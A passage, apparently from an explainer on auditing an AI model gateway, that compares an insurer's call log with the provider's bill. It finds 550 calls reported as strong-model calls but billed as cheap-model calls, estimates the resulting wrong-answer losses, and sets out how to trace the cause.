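The 40 extra calls to the middle model are harmless if the gateway's log shows that they timed out and the gateway retried them. The insurer received only one answer to each of those requests, but the provider charged for both attempts.

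The other difference is serious. The gateway reported 550 calls as calls to the strong model, but the provider billed them as calls to the cheap one. The insurer's log matches the gateway's only because its model names were copied from the gateway's responses.

An accounts department that looks only for overcharging would miss this, because the bill is $26.40 lower than it should be. Based on the average quality figures, the switch would cause about 121 more wrong answers. If these were coverage questions, where each wrong answer costs $20, the loss would be about $2,420.

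The gateway's operator had little to gain from the switch because the insurer pays the provider directly, so an unreported fallback or a labelling fault is more likely than fraud. To find the cause, staff can match individual requests by number and time, starting with the days when the counts differ. They should ask the operator for its list of attempts and check whether the 550 requests coincide with failures of the strong model. Until the operator explains those requests, the insurer should send coverage questions directly to the provider.
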